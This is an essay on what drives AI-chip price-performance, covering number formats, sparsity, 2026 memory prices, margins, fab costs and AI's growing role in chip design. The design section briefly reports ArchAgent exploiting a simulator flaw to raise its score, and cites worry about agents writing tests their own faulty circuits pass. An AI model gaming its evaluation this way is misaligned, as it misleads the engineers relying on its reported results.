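The factor of 2.5 for manufacturing probably understates how much shrinking transistors contributed. Between the 28 nm and 5 nm generations, the number of transistors on a chip of a given size grew about tenfold. Designers needed those transistors to build all the new matrix units, so the same design ideas would have produced much less without better manufacturing. The 2.5 would make more sense as the saving in energy per operation, since heat limits how many transistors can work at once.

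### Which gains can continue

The two largest sources of improvement are the closest to their limits. Nvidia's chips have gone from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers in three halvings. A number cannot have fewer than one bit, so only two halvings remain. If each doubled the speed, as past halvings did, chips would become four times faster.

Even that will be difficult, because four bits can represent only 16 different values. Engineers are looking for better ways to choose them. With evenly spaced 4-bit values, the worst rounding error is 33%, but with logarithmic spacing, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the one before, it is 9%. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, which takes less energy. Another method gives every group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale, so that a few large values do not reduce the accuracy of the rest. NVIDIA's *Wide Horizons* describes a test chip that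 used 4-bit arithmetic to do nearly 100 trillion operations a second per watt, compared with about 9 trillion for the H100 using 8-bit numbers. But the test chip measures only 0.15 mm² and reached that efficiency at a very low voltage, so a full-sized product would probably gain less.

Matrix units have even less overhead left to remove. In Nvidia's most efficient instruction, overhead is down to 16% of the useful work, so removing all of it would make the arithmetic only 1.16 times as efficient.

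Sparsity has no equally clear limit. Skipping weights makes chips twice as fast today, and a chip that could skip seven of every eight weights would be eight times as fast as one that skipped none. How far this can go depends on how many weights a model can lose before its answers get worse. Dally also wants to skip zeros in the values that a model computes as it runs. These zeros are harder to exploit because they change with every input.

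Chip makers can keep adding dies to a package, but each die costs money, so this increases performance per chip more than performance per dollar. Manufacturing will also keep improving for some time, though at recent wafer prices, transistors are no longer cheaper on new nodes. Better memory circuits and memory stacked on top of the processor could help for longer, because moving data still takes far more energy than arithmetic. These gains also have physical limits, but they are further away than the one-bit limit.

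Dally expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to improve efficiency by another factor of ten, after a 1,250-fold improvement in the previous 12 years. At the previous pace, the industry would use up that tenfold gain (3.3 doublings) in about four years, by the end of 2028. Dally's estimate is rough, comes from a single slide and leaves out inventions nobody has thought of yet. More efficient AI models might add another factor of 10 to 100, but that would be progress in software.

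Moving to 8-bit numbers or adding matrix units brings a large gain for a modest research effort, but only once. A period with several such ideas makes the return to research, r, look high in any estimate based on price-performance, and r will fall after the ideas run out unless engineers find new ones. Merritt similarly writes in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, that each new processor now needs new inventions, but Dally was confident that rapid gains would continue.

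### Memory prices in 2026

Cheaper computing now depends more on the price of memory than on the price of transistors, which make up a small part of what an AI chip costs to build. By the end of 2025, memory accounted for 63% of the component costs of AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The logic dies, which hold the processor's transistors, accounted for only 13%, so a 50% rise in wafer prices would raise component costs by about 6.5%.

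Contract prices for DRAM, the standard type of working memory, roughly tripled over the last three quarters of 2026. They rose by about 80% in the second quarter, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth, according to estimates in 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). The price of HBM, which is made from DRAM, is rising too. Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, reports a forecast that it will increase from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit. That would raise the cost of the 192 gigabytes in a B200 from about $2,600 to $5,700.

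High-bandwidth memory (HBM) prices are rising mainly because of scarcity. AI chips used more than 90% of the HBM produced in 2025, and HBM needs three to four times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM. Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, adds that long-term contracts lock up a growing share of DRAM capacity. Part of the increase, however, is due to the newest version, HBM4, being more expensive to make.

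Buyers are paying more as a result. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reports that some of Nvidia's biggest customers learned in August that many servers with its chips would cost over 15% more from early 2027. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that some server makers have raised prices by up to 45% months after customers signed contracts. If price-performance normally improves by 49% a year, a 15% price increase cancels about four months of progress and a 45% increase cancels about eleven. The 49% trend does not include these increases, because it ends in 2025 and covers chips without their servers.

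The effect on total spending could be larger still. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending grows by 50%. That would mean spending on everything else falls by about 9%, which seems extreme, since capital spending must also cover buildings, power equipment and processors. The companies' own figures from earlier in the year were lower. Microsoft, for example, attributed about $25 billion of a planned $190 billion to higher component prices, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026).

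Forecasters expect DRAM prices to rise more slowly in 2027. The quarterly increases forecast in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) add up to between 8% and 31% for the year. Prices would therefore stay high, and computing would get cheaper again only as fast as new chips improve.

### How much of the price is margin

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8% in the quarter to late October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Such a high margin limits the effect of rising costs on buyers. At about 75%, a chip that costs $10,000 to make sells for $40,000, so an extra $1,000 of memory adds only 2.5% to the price if Nvidia passes on just that amount. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's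 *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That would be consistent with the company absorbing part of the cost increase.

Margins also distort comparisons between chips. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, and Nvidia's GB300 offers 2.3 times. Google designs the TPU itself and pays its manufacturing partners, whose margins are typically lower than Nvidia's, while GB300 buyers pay Nvidia's full price. If Nvidia sold the GB300 for a quarter of that price, which is roughly what it costs to make, the chip would offer about nine times the H100's performance per dollar.

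A stable margin does not affect the growth of price-performance, but a falling one would speed it up for a while. If competition cut Nvidia's margin from 75% to 50%, the $40,000 chip would sell for $20,000, and price-performance would double without any improvement in technology. A second halving would bring the price down to $10,000, which is Nvidia's cost.

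## Can chip sales pay for the growing inputs?

Chip sales can pay for ever more research only if customers spend more in total when computing gets cheaper. They probably did for much of the history of Moore's law. Today most of the growth in spending comes from demand for AI, which would be rising quickly even if chip prices did not change.

### How cheaper computing raises money for research

When computing gets cheaper, people find new uses for it. A firm that once shared one mainframe buys a computer for every desk, and later puts chips into its phones and machine tools. If the price halves and customers buy more than twice as much, the industry's revenue rises. Chip companies spend part of the extra revenue on research and factories for the next node, which makes computing cheaper again. Flamm describes this cycle in memory chips, where a rapidly growing computer market drove the development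 of the most advanced manufacturing.

This loop depends on money from chip sales, so it could work even if better computers didn't help chip engineers at all. If chip sales paid for the 18-fold rise in research behind Moore's law, that rise was a product of the loop rather than an outside input.

A larger market also lowers costs directly, because factories improve as they produce more. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) studied seven generations of memory chips and found that costs fell by about 20% each time a company's accumulated production experience doubled. Early in a chip's life, as much as 90% of output can be defective, and practice can bring that below 10%. But in five of the seven generations, experience with the previous chip did not significantly help in making the next one, so companies had to repeat most of the learning.

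Foundries may keep more of what they learn. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) estimates a similar learning rate of about 22% from 2004–2019 foundry prices, but also finds that experience with one technology lowered the cost of others. The data identify only the country where a wafer was made, so the estimates cannot fully separate a foundry's own learning from that of other foundries in the same country.

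The chip industry has always received money from governments as well as customers, and chip sales did not have to cover whatever research governments funded. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that government support was critical to the industry, especially in its early years. For example, the Taiwanese government set up TSMC in 1987. Governments in the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and India have sharply increased their support since 2020.

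### When the loop pays for itself

A simple model shows how strongly customers have to respond. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Let A be the computation that a dollar buys, so that the price of a unit of computation is 1/A. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1%. Then

quantity = A^ε

revenue = price × quantity = A^(ε−1)

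If companies spend a fixed share of revenue on research, research inputs also grow as A^(ε−1). The strength of the loop, φ, is therefore ε − 1. Growth sustains itself if rφ is at least 1, which means

ε ≥ 1 + 1/r

If r is about 5, as economists measured for transistors per chip, ε must be at least 1.2. If r is 3, a reasonable guess for the price-performance of AI chips, ε must be at least 1.33. The table shows what happens each time the price of computation halves, assuming λ = 1.

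| ε | Quantity sold | Revenue | Growth rate of A if r = 5 | Growth rate of A if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 0.7 | falls 38% | falls 44% |
| 1 | × 2 | unchanged | falls 13% | falls 21% |
| 1.2 | × 2.3 | × 1.15 | unchanged | falls 9% |
| 1.5 | × 2.8 | × 1.4 | rises 23% | rises 12% |
| 1.8 | × 3.5 | × 1.7 | rises 52% | rises 38% |

The model leaves out a lot. Rising wages make researchers more expensive, while rising incomes let customers spend more, and the formula assumes that these effects cancel out. It also assumes that sellers pass on every saving to buyers and that money turns into research without delay.

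Published estimates of ε fall on both sides of the thresholds. Estimates for memory and other chips in the 1970s and 1980s range from 1.5 to 2.3, according to Irwin and Klenow, who used 1.8. At 1.8, chip sales would have more than paid for the growing inputs, and progress should have accelerated strongly. Instead, transistors per chip kept doubling about every two years.

One likely reason is that these figures are too high for the industry as a whole. Irwin and Klenow apply them to single generations of memory chips. When a new generation gets cheaper, some of its extra sales come from customers who would otherwise have bought the older one, and those sales add much less to the industry's total revenue.

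Elasticity estimates for rented computing are lower. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrencies, cites other researchers' estimates of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, but averages of 0.63 to 0.94 across groups of virtual machines in a newer study and about 0.5 in another. For AI models, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found short-run elasticities just above 1. Part of that response comes from users switching between companies that sell the same model, so total demand responds less. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the AI marketplace OpenRouter, found that overall demand was inelastic, although some very cheap models attracted so many new uses that total consumption rose sharply.

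These lower figures probably underestimate the long-run elasticity. They mostly capture what customers do soon after a price change, but people can take years to build new products around cheaper computing. The long-run elasticity could therefore be above or below 1.2 or 1.33, so the evidence does not show that price cuts alone would keep the loop going.

### When transistors stop getting cheaper

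The loop weakens if engineers keep improving chips but the price barely falls. Suppose that price falls only as A^(−θ), where θ is 1 if the whole improvement reaches the price and 0 if none of it does. Revenue then grows as A^(θ(ε−1)), and the condition becomes

ε ≥ 1 + 1/(rθ)

Here A is the number of transistors per chip, and r = 5. A rose tenfold in the eleven years between Nvidia's 28 nm and 5 nm chips of the same size. If the cost per transistor fell by 5–9% a year over that period, θ was between about 0.25 and 0.45. For sales to pay for the growing inputs, ε then had to be at least 1.8 at the lower θ, or 1.4 at the higher one. At θ = 0, no elasticity is high enough, because customers get no price cut to respond to.

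Better chip designs have kept the price of *computation* falling, so the loop still works for companies such as Nvidia, at least until the gains from design run out. A foundry that makes transistors smaller but charges the same price per transistor has to persuade customers to pay for speed or energy savings instead.

### A timetable for the whole industry

Producing a new node takes coordination between suppliers as well as money. A foundry needs lithography machines, light-sensitive coatings, masks and design software that all work at the new dimensions, and a different company may supply each one. A supplier that is ready two years early earns nothing from its new product until the rest are ready, so one that is two years late holds up everyone else. Each has to start spending long before it knows whether the others will be ready.

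Moore's law helped to solve this problem by giving everyone the same date to aim for. Flamm describes how the prediction became an informal way to coordinate suppliers, chip makers and their customers, and later a formal one. In the early 1990s SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip companies, sponsored a national roadmap of the technologies each future node would need, in order to speed up new nodes and make American companies more competitive. The roadmap later became international, and from the mid-1990s new nodes arrived every two years instead of every three.

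Flamm, who consulted for SEMATECH in the 2000s, credits the roadmap with sustaining that faster pace for over a decade. But some of the acceleration came from Intel catching up with the memory makers. Intel had fallen three years behind them by 1991, moved to a two-year cycle, and caught up by 1997. Competition might have pushed it to do so without any roadmap.

The schedule was partly self-fulfilling, because companies spent what they needed to meet it. The roadmap reduced the risk of investing, but each supplier still had to recover its costs from sales. The last official edition, which was incomplete, came out in 2012, around the time that Intel and others reportedly left and cost reductions slowed. Intel's two-year cycle ended in 2014. Flamm's account does not establish whether the loss of coordination contributed to the slowdown or whether companies left because the schedule had become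 unrealistic.

### What each new node costs

Like research, factories and equipment are a growing input. According to Rock's law, the cost of a new chip factory doubles about every four years, or rises by about 19% a year. If companies spend a constant share of revenue on factories, revenue per new factory must double at the same rate.

The cost of a fixed amount of capacity has recently risen more slowly than Rock's law predicts for factories. Bajarin estimates that enough equipment and buildings to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and $28–30 billion at N2 and A16. TSMC began volume production at N5 in 2020 and at N2 in late 2025, so these estimates imply that the cost was doubling every six to seven years. Rock's law describes the cost of whole factories, which have also become larger.

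At full output such a plant makes 600,000 wafers a year. If it lasts five years, the capital cost per wafer is about $5,300 at N5 and between $9,300 and $10,000 at N2. That difference accounts for roughly a third of the increase in the reported wafer price, from $17,000 to $30,000. If the plant runs at half capacity, the capital cost per wafer doubles. To keep it at full output at $30,000 a wafer, the owner needs orders worth $18 billion a year.

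A single extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine costs about $200 million, and foundries need many of them. Foundries' customers also face higher design costs. Flamm cites estimates that the cost of designing an advanced system-on-chip rose from under $30 million at the 90 nm node in 2004 to $270 million at 16/14 nm in 2014. A chip that sells in small numbers cannot earn back that much, so its maker stays on an older node and stops helping to pay for new ones.

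Few companies can find enough customers to keep making the most advanced chips. By 2011 Samsung, Hynix and Micron accounted for 80–90% of DRAM sales. GlobalFoundries planned in 2016 to skip 10 nm and go straight to 7 nm, but it abandoned 7 nm in 2018. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel now offer the most advanced logic chips, and the Japanese company Rapidus is trying to join them at 2 nm. *AI demand pushes TSMC, Samsung to raise foundry prices* (Wang, 2026) reports that demand for AI chips has given TSMC and Samsung more power over prices, while Rapidus has to compete carefully on cost.

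Concentration has mixed effects on the loop. When there are fewer companies, they duplicate less of one another's research, and each can spread its costs over more wafers. But a foundry with little competition can keep its savings as profit instead of cutting prices, and then the market grows less.

TSMC can currently afford its share easily. In July 2026 it raised its capital budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, with 70–80% going to leading-edge processes (van Gerven, *TSMC raises 2026 capex to as much as $64B*, 2026). In October it raised its 2026 sales growth forecast to 44% but left the capital budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). On 10 November its board approved a further $40.9 billion for long-term expansion, including research equipment for 2027 (TMTPost, *台积电批准409亿美元资本预算，用于长期产能扩张*).

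These sums come out of sales. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's operations brought in NT$783 billion (about $25 billion) in cash, and the company spent NT$496 billion (about $16 billion) on capital projects, according to Webull's *Taiwan Semiconductor's AI Spending Spree Tests Investor Nerves*. Bank of America expects capital spending of $80–90 billion in 2027, according to TMTPost's *美银：预计台积电2027年资本开支或达900亿美元，先进制程扩产加速*. Even $90 billion would average $22.5 billion a quarter, less than the cash TSMC's operations brought in during the second quarter of 2026.

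Most of this money buys more chips rather than better ones. Research budgets can grow with sales, but research itself may not keep pace. If TSMC spent a fixed share of revenue on research, its research budget would rise by 44% in 2026. The supply of experienced process engineers cannot grow that fast, so some of the money would go to higher salaries.

### AI as the new source of money

Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion in the quarter to late October 2026, according to Xinhua, roughly double that of a year earlier. Morningstar attributes TSMC's larger capital budget to the big cloud companies, which raised their own budgets for 2027. AI has therefore become a major source of funds for new nodes.

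Lower prices explain only part of this demand. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while a dollar buys about 32% more computation each year on the longer trend. Price alone would explain this growth only if ε were about 3.3 (log 2.5 / log 1.32), far above the published estimates. With an ε of 1.2, cheaper computing would raise sales only 1.4-fold a year. The remaining growth, about 1.8-fold a year, comes from customers wanting more computing at any given price, mainly because AI models have become more useful.

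AI is useful partly because better chips made it possible to train larger models, so progress in chips created some of the new demand for them. But part of the money comes from investors who expect AI to earn profits later. Until customers' payments cover the cost of the chips, that money is an outside input, and investors can stop providing it.

AI companies will pay for more expensive transistors because transistors account for a small part of the price of what they buy. Logic dies make up about 13% of production costs, and production costs are about a quarter of Nvidia's selling price, so a 30% rise in the cost of each transistor requires a price increase of only about 1% (0.25 × 0.13 × 0.30). A buyer who is short of electricity will pay that for a chip that does more work per watt. Makers of cheap phones have much less reason to pay more for transistors because their profit margins are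 thin.

Bajarin argues that AI buyers have given the industry a new reason to build advanced nodes. These buyers judge hardware by the work it does per watt and the revenue it can earn. No earlier market was large and urgent enough to absorb such high manufacturing costs. On this view, the rising cost per transistor matters little as long as the value of AI rises faster. But Bajarin writes that "AI did not restore the old economics of Moore's Law", and expects that without AI the industry would have faced much tighter limits.

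Chipmakers used to gain new customers by making transistors cheaper for everyone. They now depend on one group, the buyers of AI chips, being willing to pay more and more. This can support rapid progress as long as that willingness keeps growing. AI has postponed the limit on chip spending, but the size of the economy will eventually restrict how much these customers can spend.

If chips take up a constant share of world output and companies spend a constant share of chip revenue on research, revenue and research spending grow only as fast as the economy. Wages also rise as the economy gets richer, so the number of researchers the industry can pay grows only about as fast as the total workforce. If the workforce grows by 1% a year and r is 3, the model's rough estimate is that price-performance would eventually improve by about 3% a year and take 23 years to double. With an r of 5, it would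 improve by about 5% a year and take 14 years.

Chip spending can rise a long way before it levels off as a share of the economy, and progress would slow gradually after that. The calculation also assumes that people still do the research. If AI systems did it instead, the number of researchers would no longer depend on the size of the human workforce.

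## How much chip research can AI do now?

AI systems can now do a large part of chip design. They write circuit descriptions, search for bugs and arrange circuits on the silicon. In several projects from 2026, they did all of this from a written specification. Manufactured chips from Google, Nvidia and OpenAI contain parts that AI designed or improved. There is much less evidence that AI can do the research behind new process nodes, where an idea usually has to be tried in a factory before anyone knows whether it works.

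### A loop that dates from the 1980s

In the early 1970s engineers drew the layers of a chip by hand. *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, published in 1983 by the IBM researchers Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi, described a way for computers to arrange circuits. A program makes random changes to a layout, keeps those that improve it, and sometimes keeps one that makes it worse so that the search does not get stuck. Later in the decade, synthesis software began to turn descriptions of what a circuit should do into logic gates.

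*Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) lists further steps. From the 1980s, software could check whether a circuit model always obeyed a stated rule. From 2012, engineers could use languages such as Chisel to generate a family of related circuits from one program, and one group completed eleven chips in five years this way. Wang declines to estimate how much faster hardware development has become, because the chips, teams and standards have changed too much to compare.

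The research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold even with the help of these tools. AI will improve on that trend only if it raises researchers' output faster than earlier generations of software did.

### Which ideas can be tested without a factory

AI search works best when a computer can score each attempt quickly and cheaply. Such scoring is much easier at some stages of chip research than at others.

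| Stage | What a computer can test | What needs a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Speed on sample programs | Speed and power use of the real chip |
| Circuit description | Whether the circuit gives the right outputs | Very little |
| Checking | Whether tests or proofs reveal a bug | Bugs that appear only at real voltages and temperatures |
| Physical layout | Wire lengths, estimated timing and heat | Actual timing and yield |
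| Lithography | The pattern that a mask should print | The printed pattern and its defects |
| Process and materials | Approximate physics and chemistry | Whether a recipe works reliably on wafers |
| Equipment design | Optics, mechanics and gas flow | Whether the machine works reliably in production |

Even at the early stages, the computer's score is only an estimate. *Architectural Claims and Design Loops*, a chapter of an online book on AI in computer architecture, describes fast models as inherently inaccurate but essential because an AI agent could not search many designs without them. *What the Architect Owns*, from the same book, warns against treating a quick estimate of average power as proof that a chip will stay cool enough under sustained use.

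### Architecture and circuits

Chip architects decide how a chip divides up its work, including which data it keeps in its fastest memory. ArchAgent, a system built on Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, designs rules for discarding data from that memory. Its rules beat the best existing ones, and it developed them three to five times faster than people had developed the earlier rules, according to the abstract reproduced by ScienceToStartup. When ArchAgent also tuned the rules to particular programs, a simulated processor completed 2.4% more instructions per cycle than with the previous best. ArchAgent also found and exploited a flaw in a popular simulator. Exploiting such a flaw can produce a good score without a better processor design.

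A less constrained search can produce larger gains. AI Beat's *When the Agent Designs the Chip* describes a project in which an agent proposed 73 changes to a small processor and an automatic check accepted ten of them. In under ten hours, those ten changes raised the processor's score on a standard benchmark by 92%. Such a large gain in so little time suggests that the original processor was far from optimised. Leading commercial chips have less room for improvement.

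AI has also improved circuits in commercial chips. *PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2021) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score, to design adders and similar arithmetic circuits. Nvidia later reported that one of these adders was 25% smaller than an equally fast one from leading design software, and that its Hopper chips contain nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits.

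AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each one automatically and builds on the best. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) applied it to an already highly optimised arithmetic circuit for a future version of Google's TPU. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, and Google's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. But conventional synthesis software independently found the same saving at a later stage, so the chip would have been no worse without AlphaEvolve.

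Language models have since moved from writing fragments of chip designs to producing larger designs. In *GPT4AIGChip* (2023), people still had to correct the interfaces of AI-generated modules and assemble them into a working accelerator. By 2026, agents could do much of this work with professional tools. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) found that agents produce better circuit descriptions if they first write a program in a language such as C++, let existing software translate it into a circuit, and then refine the result. Human designers have been slow to adopt this method, partly out of habit.

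### Checking

Mistakes are expensive because engineers cannot change a chip after it is made. In a 2024 industry survey cited by Wang, only 14% of chip projects produced a working chip on the first attempt, and 75% were behind schedule.

AI can help by choosing tests that reach parts of a design that other tests miss. *VeriSegue* (2026) combines a small reinforcement-learning system with a large language model. It trained the small system on one open-source processor, then ran the whole method on another, CVA6, for an hour at a time without retraining. The method covered every situation on the engineers' checklist in all five runs, while the best rival method did so in only two. This is good evidence that the method carries over to new designs, although the checklist includes only situations that somebody thought of.

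Design-software companies report much larger time savings. According to Wang, Synopsys reported producing checked circuit descriptions up to 50 times faster, and Cadence reported cutting one checking loop from five weeks to less than a day. These figures cover selected tasks, and multiplying them would not give the speed-up for a whole chip. In one of Wang's illustrations, writing the circuit description takes a fifth of a project's time, so making that step 20 times faster makes the whole project only 1.23 times faster.

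Wang's deeper concern is that an agent that misunderstands a requirement can write both a faulty circuit and a test that the circuit passes. Using several agents may not help, because they can share the misunderstanding. Wang therefore proposes preventing agents from changing the tests that decide whether a design is acceptable. ArchAgent's use of the simulator flaw shows that agents can exploit flaws in how their designs are tested.

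### Layout and the AlphaChip dispute

Engineers divide a chip into blocks and lay out each one separately. A block can contain hundreds of large components, mostly memory, and millions of small gates. Their positions determine how long the wires are, and long wires slow a chip down and waste energy.

*A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes a reinforcement-learning system, later named AlphaChip, that was trained to place the large components of a chip block one at a time. A conventional program then placed the gates, and the system was scored on estimated wire length and congestion. After practising on earlier blocks, it could lay out a new one in under six hours. The Google researchers found its layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, who could take months.

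Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt the unreleased parts of Google's method and tested it on public designs. Simulated annealing, which dates from 1983, often matched or beat Google's method, as did commercial software. They also found that Google's code started from rough positions produced by commercial software, a step the original paper had not described. Igor Markov, a researcher at Synopsys, argued that Google had chosen weak baselines and withheld the data others would need to check its results.

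Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Cheng and colleagues had not tested the same method, because they had skipped the practice on earlier blocks, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, and stopped training too early. According to the reply, leaving out the rough starting positions did not make AlphaChip's layouts worse. *Nature* reviewed the original AlphaChip paper and let it stand, with an addendum.

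The reply's point about practice is convincing, because the original paper's main idea was learning from earlier blocks. But the reply does not settle whether AlphaChip beats well-tuned conventional software, because Google's best evidence comes from confidential TPU blocks. Google's figures do show growing use and improving results in real products. AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks in the TPU v5e, with wires 3.2% shorter than in the human experts' layouts, 15 blocks in the v5p (4.5% shorter) and 25 in the sixth-generation Trillium (6.2% shorter).

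Shortening the wires in some blocks by 6% improves the whole chip by less than 6%. *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) found that methods with the best intermediate scores, such as wire length, often produced disappointing finished layouts. AI chips have been improving by much more than 6% between generations, so AlphaChip can explain only a small part of the progress from one TPU to the next. It may help more by saving engineers' time.

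### Lithography and manufacturing research

Light spreads as it passes through the very small openings in a lithography mask, which distorts the pattern printed on the wafer. Software predicts this distortion and adjusts the mask to compensate. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys reported that graphics chips made some of these calculations 40 to 60 times faster, according to Wang. Most of this gain came from running existing methods on better hardware, though Nvidia has said that generative AI can roughly double the speed again.

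Using current chips to calculate the masks for future chips is the most direct form of the hardware feedback loop. But it speeds up only the calculation. The foundry still has to make the masks and process the wafers, which takes about 12 to 20 weeks.

Process research is harder to automate because each experiment uses expensive wafers and produces little data. *Human–Machine Collaboration for Improving Semiconductor Process Development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) used a computer game to compare engineers with algorithms. Players had to find machine settings to etch a deep, narrow hole, and paid a realistic price for each simulated experiment. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. Algorithms working alone usually did worse because they lacked the engineers' knowledge of where to start. When the engineer made the early decisions and an algorithm made the final adjustments,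 the cost fell by about half.

The algorithms in that study were statistical search methods. Today's language models can draw on much more chemistry and physics, and could probably make better early decisions. But the study's engineers also worked in a simulation, and nobody yet has a simulator accurate enough to replace experiments on wafers for a real new process.

The reported gains in working factories are modest. Wang cites an industry analysis in which AI raised the output of selected equipment by 3–5%. A study at the chipmaker NXP proposed dropping 42–74% of the test items for some finished chips, but the percentage of test time saved could be quite different, and fewer tests may let more faulty chips through. Both changes could make chips cheaper without helping to build smaller transistors. There is even less public evidence on AI in equipment design.

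### Complete designs and working chips

The most important recent case is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, designed to run AI models rather than train them. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and Broadcom had taken nine months to get the chip from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. OpenAI said its models had accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process". Jalapeño has since come back from the factory, and Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that it runs at 1.70 GHz in OpenAI's laboratories.

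OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt at peak as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300, depending on the model, based on each chip's rated power. The company used AI to explore possible designs, shorten the cycle of designing and checking, and fit more arithmetic into the same chip. In November OpenAI described the circuit changes as expert-level, and reported that its models had also improved existing processor designs and produced one from a specification.

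It is unclear how much of Jalapeño's advantage came from AI. The chip uses TSMC's 3 nm process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips use an older process from the 5 nm family. Jalapeño's designers also gave up efficient training so that the chip would run models well. OpenAI credits the speed of development partly to its engineers and to Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon.

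The nine-month figure is also hard to interpret. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI halved the typical development time. But *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about 16 months from the first hiring, in mid-2024, to tape-out, and still considers that extremely fast for such a chip. That timeline puts tape-out in late 2025, so the models that helped design Jalapeño were about a year behind today's.

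Start-ups have given AI more of the work, but on chips that haven't been manufactured. In August 2026 Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI accelerator for robots, drones and similar devices. Two people wrote the specification, and the company's AI system wrote the circuit description, the checks and the low-level software in under two weeks. *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, reports that the tests covered more than 95% of the code and functions in each block.

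Redwood runs real language models, but on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. From measurements on the FPGA, Architect Labs projects that Redwood manufactured as its own chip would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as a small Nvidia computer built on the same 8 nm process. The analyst Peddie writes in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* that the project "remains a prototype and a projection". The FPGA test is still good evidence that the logic works, but much weaker evidence of the final chip's power use or speed, which depend on its physical layout.

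The company's next design, Frostbite, tested whether agents could also invent the architecture. People chose 25 test programs, and the agents could use ten of them to tune the design. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that the agents searched research papers, revived a 1990 idea about running programs as networks, and carried the design through to a layout. In simulation, Frostbite was 6.0 times as efficient as a simple conventional core on the ten tuning programs and 3.8 times as efficient on the other 15, which are the better guide to new software. The team deleted the agents' first specification, which was 141 pages long, after finding that many of its numbers were physically impossible.

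Verkor, another start-up, had an agent design a processor in 12 hours using an existing instruction set, according to TechSpot. *CHIA* (2026), a framework for AI-driven hardware research, cites a later Verkor project in which an agent built an AI accelerator in 80 hours. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which one person, working evenings and weekends, directed a group of agents from an application to tape-out in five weeks. The design went to a shared production run, in which many small projects split the cost.

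| Project | What people did | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño | Led the design, with AI doing parts of it | Working chips in a laboratory |
| Redwood | Wrote the specification | Working on an FPGA |
| Frostbite | Chose the test programs and reviewed the work | Layout and simulation |
| *AI with Authority* | One person directed the agents | Sent for manufacture |

Other companies have so far announced more goals than results. Goldie and Mirhoseini, who led AlphaChip, later founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to use AI to improve chips and those chips to improve AI. Its first release, described in its *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*, is a version of the language model behind its design platform, not a chip. *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (Li, 2026) describes the start-up Nova Silicon's plan for a large organisation of AI agents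 that designs chips without human help. Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it wants to design its own chips, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

### Faster engineers or fewer engineers

Design software has always made engineers faster, but companies still needed more of them. Sunil Shenoy, a former Intel executive quoted by 华尔街见闻, recalls that one or two engineers could design a chip forty years ago. Better tools then made larger chips possible, and those chips needed large teams. AI may differ from earlier tools in that it can do an engineer's whole task, including deciding what to try next after a failed test.

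Whether AI assists chip researchers or replaces them matters for the feedback loop. If AI doubled the output of every chip researcher, it would add as much effective research as TSMC and the equipment makers used to add in six or seven years. This large gain would happen only once unless the tools kept improving. If AI replaced the researchers, the number of human researchers would no longer limit the total amount of research.

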